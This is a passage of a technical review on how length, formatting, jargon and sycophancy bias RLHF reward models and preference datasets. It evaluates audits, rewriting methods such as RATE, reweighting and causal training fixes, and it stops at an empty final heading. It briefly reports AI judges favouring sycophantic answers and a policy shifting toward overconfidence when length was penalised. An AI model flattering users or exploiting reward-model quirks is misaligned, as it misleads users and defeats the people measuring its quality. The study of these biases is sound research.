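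To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues recorded how confident each reward model was about each training pair. The models had almost no confidence about most pairs. Where they were confident, they usually scored the longer response higher, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter response had been preferred. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a few easy pairs, in which the longer response was preferred, dominate training. An overall percentage does not show whether a dataset contains such a group.

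Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy. It requires discarding at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD, but losing a ninth of the data is unlikely to explain why accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance. If the test pairs kept the original imbalance, part of the fall came from giving up a cue that still predicted the preferred response in them.

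RLCD is more puzzling, because balancing hardly changed the reward model's correlation with length. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that the bias is hard to eliminate. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned to detect the unhelpful instruction from features such as missing detail. Balancing equalises how often longer and shorter responses are preferred, but it does not balance those other features. Detailed responses to new prompts also tend to be long, so a reward model that gave no weight to length itself could still show a strong correlation with it.

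The pattern also appears in HH-RLHF. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen response was longer in 58% of its test pairs. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 81% of those pairs correctly, but only 57% of the pairs in which the rejected response was longer. For one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%.

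A reward model can show such a gap without relying too much on length. If length carries some information about the labels, even the best possible predictor would tend to pick the longer response when in doubt, so it would be wrong more often when the shorter one won. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may favour longer responses to some degree, since they often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

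Testing only on pairs that go against the usual pattern has the opposite weakness. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of unedited chatbot responses in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they preferred and at least as heavily formatted. These pairs can expose a reward model that favors longer responses too strongly, but a model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

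### Why an audit can't establish a taste

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited 2,500 pairs from the Skywork reward data, which many open reward models have trained on. GPT-4o marked which responses used a list format and which contained jargon. When only one response in a pair used a list format, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%.

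The figure for structure could reflect a preference for lists, but it could also arise without one. In the earlier two-generator example, the longer response won 66% of the time although labellers cared only about correctness. If the strong generator had written more lists instead of longer answers, an audit would have found nearly the same figure as in the Skywork data. The Skywork collection also combines several datasets, so a list may indicate which dataset a pair came from or which model wrote the response. In the video benchmarks, the generator's identity alone predicted preferences well.

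An audit can also miss a real preference about length. In the two-generator example, 310 of the 620 pairs that differed in length were ties on correctness. Suppose labellers like brevity and pick the shorter response in 255 of those ties (82%). The longer response then wins the other 55 ties and the 255 pairs in which it alone is correct, which is half of the 620, so an audit would find no connection between length and labellers' choices.

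Recording correctness would resolve both cases, provided the analyst thought to measure it and enough equally correct pairs differed in the feature under study.

The jargon figure could also be due to chance. The 54.4% is based only on pairs in which one response contained jargon. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs were of this kind, a result that far from 50% would occur by chance about one time in 20.

### When truthful responses also follow instructions

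Audits of correctness have the same problem as audits of style, because responses that are good in one way tend to be good in others. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's ratings of truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these ratings to test how such a correlation affects a reward model.

They set aside the dataset's own preferences and computed new labels from the score

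$$r(x,y) = \tfrac14 z_1 + \tfrac34 z_2,$$

where $z_1$ is the truthfulness rating and $z_2$ the instruction-following rating. The response with the higher score won, and a coin toss settled ties. They then assembled four training sets of 15,000 pairs. The labelling rule was the same in all four, but the correlation between the two differences in rating varied from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received numerical representations of the texts from Llama-3-8B and never saw the ratings.

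One set of test pairs had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only pairs in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on reversed pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

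As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on similar pairs but by 6.7 points on reversed pairs, to not far above chance. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the same source would miss most of this loss. Judging by the correlation in the full dataset, ordinary training on UltraFeedback falls near the third column.

The 4.8-point difference at zero correlation arises because pairs are harder to rank when one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. The two ratings then have opposite effects on the score, so the responses' scores are closer together. Only the further decline along the bottom row reflects the training correlation.

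The labelling rule also implies what an audit would have found. If the differences in the two ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, the more truthful response wins 60% of pairs when the differences are uncorrelated, 78% when their correlation is 0.63 and 89% when it is 0.9. Truthfulness has a weight of one quarter in all three cases. At the higher correlations, most of what an audit would attribute to truthfulness is due to instruction-following.

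The experiment is artificial in ways that affect the size of the result. The reward models used fixed text representations, which may capture truthfulness poorly, and a fully trained reward model might do better on the reversed pairs. The 0.63 may also partly reflect GPT-4's general impression of each response influencing both ratings. Neither point changes the direction of the effect, because the experiment altered only the mix of pairs.

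### Why RATE rewrites twice

Rewriting tries to supply the pairs that an audit lacks. For a feature $W$ such as length, the aim is to estimate the average of

$$R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0)),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of one response that differ only in having or lacking the feature. A language model can write the missing version, but it usually changes other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting the rewrite. Their procedure has four steps.

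1. Take a response and record whether it has the feature.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the feature again in the text it has just written.
4. Score the two rewritten texts and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.

Averaging these differences over many responses gives the estimated effect. Write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. For a response that starts with the feature, the difference is

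$$R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

This formula omits the original response because comparing it with a rewrite would mix the effect of the feature with the effects of rewriting itself.

Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem by estimating how an opening vowel, which should not matter, affects the scores of film reviews. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, unasked, corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. As they added more errors, the estimates from single rewrites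 and from simple comparisons of the original reviews moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the rewriter must correct spelling as readily when adding the feature as when removing it. Second, the reward for those changes must add to the reward for everything else. If a reward model rewarded correct spelling only in long responses, for example, the effects of corrected spelling would no longer cancel.

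The first assumption is less plausible for length, because a rewriter usually lengthens a text by adding content. In one example, a roughly typed answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer rewrite scored 0.174, and a second rewrite meant to shorten it again scored 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.010 with the double rewrite and 0.040 with the single rewrite. Part of the difference comes from tidier writing, which the correction is meant to remove. But the second rewrite also kept some of the added explanation, so in this case the correction may remove part of the effect of length as well.

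Some rewrites fail more obviously. When Reber and colleagues asked for a neutral question about folding clothes to be rewritten with a different sentiment, the result mentioned clothes that were "frustratingly square". When they asked for a more positive version of a reply that requested clarification, GPT-4o answered the user's question instead. They inspected samples by hand and avoided datasets in which the feature made little sense, but they concede that judging a rewrite is still subjective.

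Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Comparing long and short responses in existing datasets gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. They suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. An audit of a reward model's scores can therefore go wrong in the same way as an audit of human labels.

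### Five features, judged by people and reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to compare reward models directly with people. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. The queries for the first three were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion. The vagueness queries asked about research on language technology, and most came from an existing set of human-written questions.

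GPT-4o answered each query, then rewrote the answer twice, once to strengthen the feature being studied and once to weaken it. Three people judged each resulting pair, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness. The researchers then compared the majority judgments with the outputs of four reward models trained on the Skywork data.

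The skew rate is how often a model chose the version in which a feature was stronger. The miscalibration rate is how often the model's choice differed from the human majority's. Despite its name, it does not involve predicted probabilities. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only 12.6% for structure.

The figure for jargon is worse than it looks, because the reward models' choices gave essentially no information about which version people would prefer. People chose the version with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree about 49% of the time.

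Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the choice of response. The average correlation over the five features was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a reward model's choices. Both averages come from the rewritten pairs, so the human average describes how people reacted to exaggerated features, not how the labels in the Skywork data were distributed. It also hides the fact that people liked structure very much.

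When used as judges, the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now superseded, chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it less often than people did.

The rewritten pairs often differ in more than the named feature. In an illustrative pair about exercise, the longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily duration and a stress hormone, and it says people "may experience" benefits instead of stating plainly that exercise improves health. Someone who rejected it could have disliked the padding, the technical words or the hedging. The instructions for vagueness asked for one version to cover many aspects in little depth and the other to cover a single aspect in more depth, so those pairs also compare breadth with depth.

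The human sample is also small, with 85 to 98 pairs per feature after Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and split votes. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the remaining length pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. That is still clearly below the reward models' 60.1%, but agreement on individual pairs was poor. The published agreement rates imply that all three people gave the same verdict on only 14 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 85 for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree a quarter of the time, although these people could also declare a tie. A reward model can hardly be expected to match a majority that could easily have gone the other way, so for these two features the skew rates are more informative than the miscalibration rates.

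### Where the two kinds of evidence disagree

The audits and people's reactions to rewritten responses agree most clearly on structure. In the audit, responses with a list structure won more often than those without, and people liked the same content better when GPT-4o gave it more structure. For jargon and length, people's reactions contradicted the audits.

| Feature | Wins in unedited pairs | People's choices after rewriting | Reward models' choices after rewriting |
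|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% (Skywork) | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% (Skywork) | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | 56–63% (WebGPT, Stack, RLCD and HH-RLHF) | 33.7% | 60.1% |

A likely explanation is that jargon and length accompany other good qualities more often in ordinary responses than in rewritten ones. An answer with technical terms may come from a more capable model or contain more precise information, and a longer answer may cover more of the question. Rewriting is meant to add the terms or the words without those benefits. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the audits measure a natural effect and the rewriting tests come closer to measuring an isolated one, so both sets of numbers could be right.

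Differences in the prompts and labellers could also explain the result. Jargon may please the people who asked the questions in the Skywork data but annoy crowdworkers who are reading answers to other people's questions. Having the same people judge both the original pairs and rewritten versions of them would help separate these explanations.

For jargon, the reward models' choices fall between the other two columns, as one would expect if the models had learned that jargon accompanies good answers but had only partly learned to recognise what makes those answers good. Length fits this account less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with the labels in the Skywork sample about as strongly as with people's judgements of the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter version. The training labels therefore show no obvious tilt toward longer answers that would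 explain why the reward models prefer them. That preference might come from a small group of easy pairs of the kind Singhal and colleagues describe.

Newer reward models can instead be biased against longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where length doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. They paired a wrong answer with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a wordier version averaging 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but often picked the wordy ones. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, did worse when the correct answer was wordy.

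Fein and colleagues also put a phrase expressing uncertainty in front of correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This change is easier to interpret than a full rewrite because the rest of the text stays the same. The wordy answers went through a rewriter once but the wrong answers did not, so part of the penalty on wordy answers could be due to the rewriter's style. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) avoids that imbalance by comparing lengthened and shortened versions of the same response.

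### Training on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to repair the reward models. They found training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they added 250 ordinary examples to keep the data from becoming too unusual. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's choices to find features worth targeting, then builds pairs of the same form.

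Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the skew rates of the reward models and of people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
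| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average improvement comes entirely from vagueness and jargon. For the other three features, the intervals include zero, and two of the estimates point toward more disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases in disagreement to overcorrection, since the reward models already chose structured responses about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often than people did.

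The way the pairs were built makes overcorrection likely. Nobody judged the new pairs, so each label is right only if adding the feature to the rejected response doesn't make it better than the chosen one. That is plausible for vagueness, but it often won't hold for structure, because people strongly prefer the structured version of an answer, and a neat list could make them choose a slightly worse response. The rewriting test should therefore come before the repair, to show whether people dislike the feature at all.

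The repair also has GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected response in each new pair, which creates the imbalance that RATE was designed to remove. A reward model could lower its training loss by learning to reject GPT-4o's editing style. This shortcut can't explain the improvement on the test pairs, because GPT-4o had rewritten both responses in those. It could still do harm on other data, and rewriting the chosen response as well, without adding the feature, would guard against it.

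A repair that looks successful on test pairs may move a bias to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small Llama model with reinforcement learning. Its responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias has disappeared or shifted to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response, because training produces new responses in which the features occur in different combinations. Bharadwaj and colleagues evaluated their repaired reward models on fixed pairs. To find out whether the repair removed the bias or shifted it, a developer would have to train a language model against the repaired reward model, or use it to select responses,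 and check the results for several features.

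## Methods that correct for how responses were chosen

Several methods correct for how developers chose a dataset's responses. Reweighting the existing labels requires knowing how likely each pair was to appear. Adjusting for recorded variables requires knowing what influenced both the pair and its label. Adding rewritten pairs to the training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, requires knowing which properties make a response good.

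### Weighting by known probabilities

Inverse-propensity weighting gives each observation a weight of one divided by the probability of observing it. Suppose a website lets people compare chatbots, and model A faces the strong model B in 80 comparisons and the weak model C in 20. It wins 32 comparisons against B (40%) and 18 against C (90%), so its overall win rate is 50%. That figure reflects the site's schedule as well as people's preferences. The probability of facing B was 0.8, so each comparison with B gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each comparison with C gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5:

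$$\frac{32 \times 1.25 + 18 \times 5}{80 \times 1.25 + 20 \times 5} = \frac{130}{200} = 65\%.$$

The weighted estimate is the win rate A would have if it faced both opponents equally often. It is less precise than the raw estimate because it depends heavily on 20 comparisons. The 100 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

The developers of Chatbot Arena described weights of this kind in 2024. They choose which models to compare, so they know the probability of each pairing and can schedule uncertain match-ups more often without distorting the scores. Given enough votes, the weights make no difference if the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, but they matter when it doesn't. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, weighting gives all three responses the same score however often each pair appears.

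Such weights correct for which models are compared, but not for what their responses contain. In the two-generator example, the longer response won 60% of the time even though the developer drew both generators at random with known, equal probabilities. To remove length's advantage by weighting, an analyst would have to know which responses were correct. Among the mixed pairs, only the longer response was correct in 255 and only the shorter one in 55. Weights of 0.61 and 2.82 would make these two groups count equally, and the longer response would then win half the time. If the dataset had no pairs in which only the shorter response was correct, weighting could not balance the two groups.

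### Estimating either the generator or the preferences

A developer may want to know how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those in an existing dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate this without collecting new labels. They assume that one generator wrote both responses in each pair, independently of each other. The weight of a response is how much more likely the new model is to write it than the generator was:

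$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Either response in a pair can stand in for a response from the new model, with the other as its opponent. When we average over these two choices, each pair contributes half the weight of its winner.

For example, suppose the generator writes detailed answers 20% of the time and brief ones 80% of the time, while the new model writes detailed answers 60% of the time. People prefer a detailed answer to a brief one 70% of the time and choose at random between two of the same kind. Detailed answers have a weight of 3 and brief ones a weight of 0.5. In 1,000 pairs from the generator, the winner is detailed 264 times and brief 736 times, so the estimate is

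$$\frac{264 \times 3 + 736 \times 0.5}{2 \times 1{,}000} = 58\%,$$

which is exactly how often people would prefer the new model's answer.

An analyst could instead train a preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and average its predictions for the new model's responses. This direct estimate is wrong if the preference model is wrong, while the weighted estimate is wrong if the analyst has misjudged the generator. Xu and colleagues combine them by adding a correction to the direct estimate:

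$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[w(x_i,y_i) - w(x_i,y_i')\big]\big[L_i - \hat g(x_i,y_i,y_i')\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $L_i$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. If the preference model is right, its errors average out to zero, and so does the correction, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the error in the direct estimate. In the example, the table shows what happens when the preference model always predicts 50% and when the analyst believes that the generator writes detailed answers 40% of the time.

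| | Right about the generator | Wrong about the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right preference model | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong preference model | 58% | 53% |

This property, called double robustness, means that with enough data the estimate is correct if either component is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so it can be much smaller than either error alone.

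Xu and colleagues checked this on generated film reviews, where they could calculate the true value, 0.681. To make each component wrong, they replaced the preference model with random numbers and the generator with its version from before fine-tuning. The error was large and barely shrank beyond 800 pairs when both components were wrong, but it was much smaller when either one was right.

They also used the estimator to train language models. GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts to those from models trained with seven variants of DPO between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On HH-RLHF, a version with a Bradley–Terry preference model did about as well as DPO.

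The weights can become very large for long texts. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the generator did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The theory requires a fixed upper limit on the weights, which is a form of positivity. Xu and colleagues cap the weights in training, which stops a few responses from dominating but reintroduces some bias.

Double robustness does not protect against confounding. Xu and colleagues assume ignorability, because in their set-up the responses depend only on the prompt, and the probability of preferring one depends only on the prompt and the two responses. In the earlier example with the doctors, 75% of the recorded labels favoured the technical response, although only 55% of all users would have. A preference model that fits those labels perfectly will predict 75%, and knowing the generator's exact probabilities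 won't correct the error. Best-of-N pairs don't fit the set-up either, because the two responses are no longer independent draws from the generator.

### Ratings that users choose to give

Users of a chatbot rate only some of the responses they see, so their ratings have a propensity too, namely the probability that someone who sees a response will rate it. Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, weight feedback by this propensity when they train a reward model. (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* gives the same name to a different method, which aims to stop reward models from relying on shortcuts such as length.)

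The weights work when the decision to rate depends on something the service records. Suppose 1,000 people see answers about code and 1,000 see ordinary chat. Half of the coding users and 80% of the chat users are satisfied, so the true average is 65%. If 20% of the coding users and 5% of the chat users leave a rating, the service receives 140 positive ratings out of 250, or 56%. Weighting each coding rating by 5 and each chat rating by 20 brings the average back to 65%.

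These corrections fail when the decision to rate a response depends on the user's opinion of it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer, and 5% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones rate it. The service receives 30 positive and 80 negative ratings, so 27% are positive instead of 60%. An analyst who estimates the propensity from the prompt and response alone will get 11% for every user, so all ratings receive equal weight and the estimate stays at 27%. Asking a random sample of users for ratings, as in the experiments that Jin and Syrgkanis combine with logs, would reveal the gap.

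Clicks, copies and skips are harder to interpret than ratings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such data contain no definite negative examples, and that responses differ in how likely they are to draw any feedback. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have had no reason to copy it.

### Adjusting for recorded confounders

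If a dataset records the confounder, an analyst can compare labels within each of its values and then average over the population. This is called backdoor adjustment. Write $u$ for a value of the confounder and $\text{do}(\cdot)$ for showing people a prompt and pair regardless of what they would otherwise have seen:

$$P\big(L \mid \text{do}(x,y,y')\big) = \sum_u P(L \mid x,y,y',u)\,P(u).$$

In the example with the doctors, 80% of doctors and 30% of other users prefer the technical response. The formula weights the two groups equally, which gives the correct figure of 55% rather than the recorded 75%.

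*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPO. In its causal graph for HH-RLHF, the confounder is the worker's task (helpfulness or red-teaming), which influences both the prompt and the label. For SHP, the confounder is the Reddit community (one of 18), which influences the responses as well as the prompt and the label. The method assumes that the dataset records every confounder. It inserts a value of the confounder into the prompt, calculates the DPO loss, repeats this for other values and averages the losses.

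The published algorithm, however, doesn't carry out the adjustment in the formula. The formula requires how people in each group would judge a pair, but the algorithm reuses the one recorded label for every group. In the doctor example, it would count each label once under "doctor" and once under "other user". The technical response would win 75% of the time under both, so the average would still be 75%. Counting each label only under the labeller's own group would avoid this, but it would not solve the problem in HH-RLHF, where the original data contain no helpfulness labels for responses to red-teaming prompts.

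Le and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than DPO on held-out pairs for all three models they trained, by 3 to 6 percentage points on SHP and 1 to 3 on HH-RLHF. Every accuracy they give is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. The held-out labels have the same confounding as the training labels, so higher accuracy on them can't show that the method removed the confounding. When a language model judged the trained models' answers, the method had the best win rate in five of six settings. In the sixth, the largest model on HH-RLHF, its win rate was 57.5%, compared with 58.2% for DPO and 59.9% for another variant of DPO.

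### Adjusting for length

Le and colleagues warn against adjusting for anything that the prompt or responses cause, because doing so can create spurious associations. Adjusting for a response's length raises a related problem, because it removes part of what people are judging.

In 2024, Chatbot Arena's developers began adjusting their scores for style. They added differences between the two responses in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold text to the regression that estimates each model's strength. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do against responses of the same length and format. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 similarly adds length to a logistic regression that predicts the preferred response (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RRM*).

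This adjustment works well if the extra words are padding. Suppose every 100 extra words raise a response's score by 0.5 points, and model A writes 200 words more than model B on average. If A beats B 73% of the time, its lead is one point, and the adjustment removes all of it, so the two models look equally good. That is the right conclusion if people choose the longer answer out of habit, but not if they prefer A because it explains steps that B leaves out. The votes and word counts are the same in both cases, and the short, complete answers that could distinguish the two cases may be rare.

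The same ambiguity affects reward models that separate length from quality during training. ODIN trains separate outputs for quality and length, and makes the quality output independent of length. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, replacing an ordinary reward model with ODIN shortened the trained model's responses from 2,416 to 1,559 characters. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 48.3%, but its unadjusted win rate fell from 41.1% to 37.1%. Whether the model improved depends on what the shorter responses left out. A developer could find out by asking people whether those responses lacked anything they needed.

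### Pairing responses with other prompts

Adjusting for measured features corrects only for those features. Pooling generators can weaken unknown cues before labelling, and RRM tries to weaken them afterwards. In RRM's causal graph, a contextual signal and an artifact both influence the label. The signal depends on how well the responses suit the prompt, while the artifact depends on the responses alone. RRM aims to remove the artifact's influence without having to specify what the artifact is.

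For each prompt, Liu and colleagues take the two original responses and add four that belong to other prompts. They label the new pairs by rule. A response to the actual prompt beats one to another prompt, and two responses to other prompts tie. Each original pair yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties.

In those eight pairs, the winner is the original chosen response four times and the original rejected response four times, and the losers are an equal mix of chosen and rejected responses too. A long answer is therefore no more likely to win than a short one. If length predicted the original labels with an accuracy of 0.75, its accuracy over all nine untied pairs would be

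$$\frac{0.75 + 8 \times 0.5}{9} = 0.53.$$

But length predicts the original labels as well as before. A reward model can fit all 15 pairs by rewarding length only in answers that suit the prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that the artifact has no causal effect on the label in their data, but their proof relies on the new pairs, in which at least one response is off-topic. Nearly all the responses a reward model scores in use are on-topic.

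Evidence suggests that staying on topic is a poor predictor of which response people prefer. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* describes a model that reconstructs the prompt from a response. Its reconstruction errors distinguished human-preferred responses from stylistic rewrites of them with up to 87.7% accuracy, but distinguished chosen from rejected responses about half the time, no better than chance.

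RRM nevertheless helped in practice. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on about 700,000 pairs from eight sources and a second on 2.4 million, adding new pairs that the first model performed poorly on. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote shorter responses (1,723 characters), and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Its unadjusted win rate also rose, from 41.1% to 43.3%, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the length adjustment.

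In another test, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of chosen responses and no rejected ones. The ordinary reward model learned to favour the phrase, and RRM favoured it less. The ties, which should teach a reward model to ignore artifacts, contributed little to the main results. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate was still 51.7%.

The graph also treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant to quality. Some errors, such as a wrong sum, are errors whatever the prompt, but RRM labels two off-topic responses as tied even if only one contains such an error. This may help explain why accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Accuracy on safety rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in this experiment, although the rules could reduce it by labeling a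 harmful but relevant answer as better than any response to another prompt, including a refusal.

### Rewriting responses to change their quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) describes Crome, which adds pairs that differ in quality. In its causal graph, a response has causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and format. The true reward depends only on the prompt and the causal attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the causal attributes that matter for a prompt, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. Crome always labels the better version "chosen". For spurious attributes, Crome, like RRM, presents pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties, rather than rewriting the attributes directly.

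The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when the scores are equal. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared them on RewardBench. These results are for Gemma-2-9B models that read both responses together.

| | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
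|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also beat RRM on average in the other five comparisons, which used different language models or a Bradley–Terry reward model. But it did worse than RRM on hard chat questions in three of the six comparisons. RRM's effects on safety and reasoning were opposite in sign to those Liu and colleagues found with other training data, so its results by category don't seem very stable.

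Some of Crome's advantage comes from what the rewriting model has learned. When the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B wrote the new responses, Crome led RRM by 2.6 points instead of 5.3. No person judges the new pairs, so the reward model learns the rewriting model's standard of quality. If that standard favors answers with more caveats, Crome will train the reward model to score those answers higher.

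Crome has one advantage over the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which edited only rejected responses. In Crome, Gemini writes both improved versions, which are always chosen, and worsened versions, which are always rejected. If the two are about equally common, Gemini's writing style won't predict the label.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only slowly with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones unchanged. Real rewrites often break this assumption, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. The ties are supposed to correct for this, but as in RRM, they don't stop the reward model from rewarding length in relevant answers.

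### Separating content from length

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) varies the content and length of responses separately. In its causal graph, the prompt influences both content and length, which together produce the response that the reward model scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote shorter or longer versions of a response with the same meaning, and versions of about the same length with different content.

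Kim and colleagues started from 50,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer and used a small reward model to look for length bias. They counted a pair as biased if most of the changes in length reversed which response the model scored higher, and 47.4% of the pairs met this test. The figure describes the reward model rather than the people who labelled the data, because the human labels had been discarded before the responses were scored.

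For biased pairs, they added the rewrites that had reversed the verdict, labeled with the new verdict. They also added pairs in which the original response beat a version of similar length with worse content. These labels are right only if the rewrites preserve meaning and the reward model judges well when lengths match. If shortening an answer removed a useful detail, the reversal would be justified, and the new label would teach the reward model to ignore that detail's value.

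The results for the reward model are weak. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. This is no better than chance, but it does mean the reward model stopped systematically choosing the longer response. Its average on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before the change and 50.6% after it.

The language models trained with these reward models give better evidence. Kim and colleagues measured the language models' win rates on AlpacaEval against Llama 2 7B Chat, an old Meta model.

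| Reward model used in training | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Content and length separated | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

The last two models wrote responses of similar length, but one won almost three times as often before adjustment, so shorter responses alone can't explain the improvement. ODIN did poorly here but raised the length-adjusted win rate in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so how much suppressing length hurts performance seems to depend on the model and data.

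Editing can introduce new cues. In the length-matched pairs, which make up about half of the added data, GPT-4o-mini wrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to reject GPT-4o-mini's style. RATE avoids this problem when measuring a bias by rewriting responses a second time.

### Randomising the features

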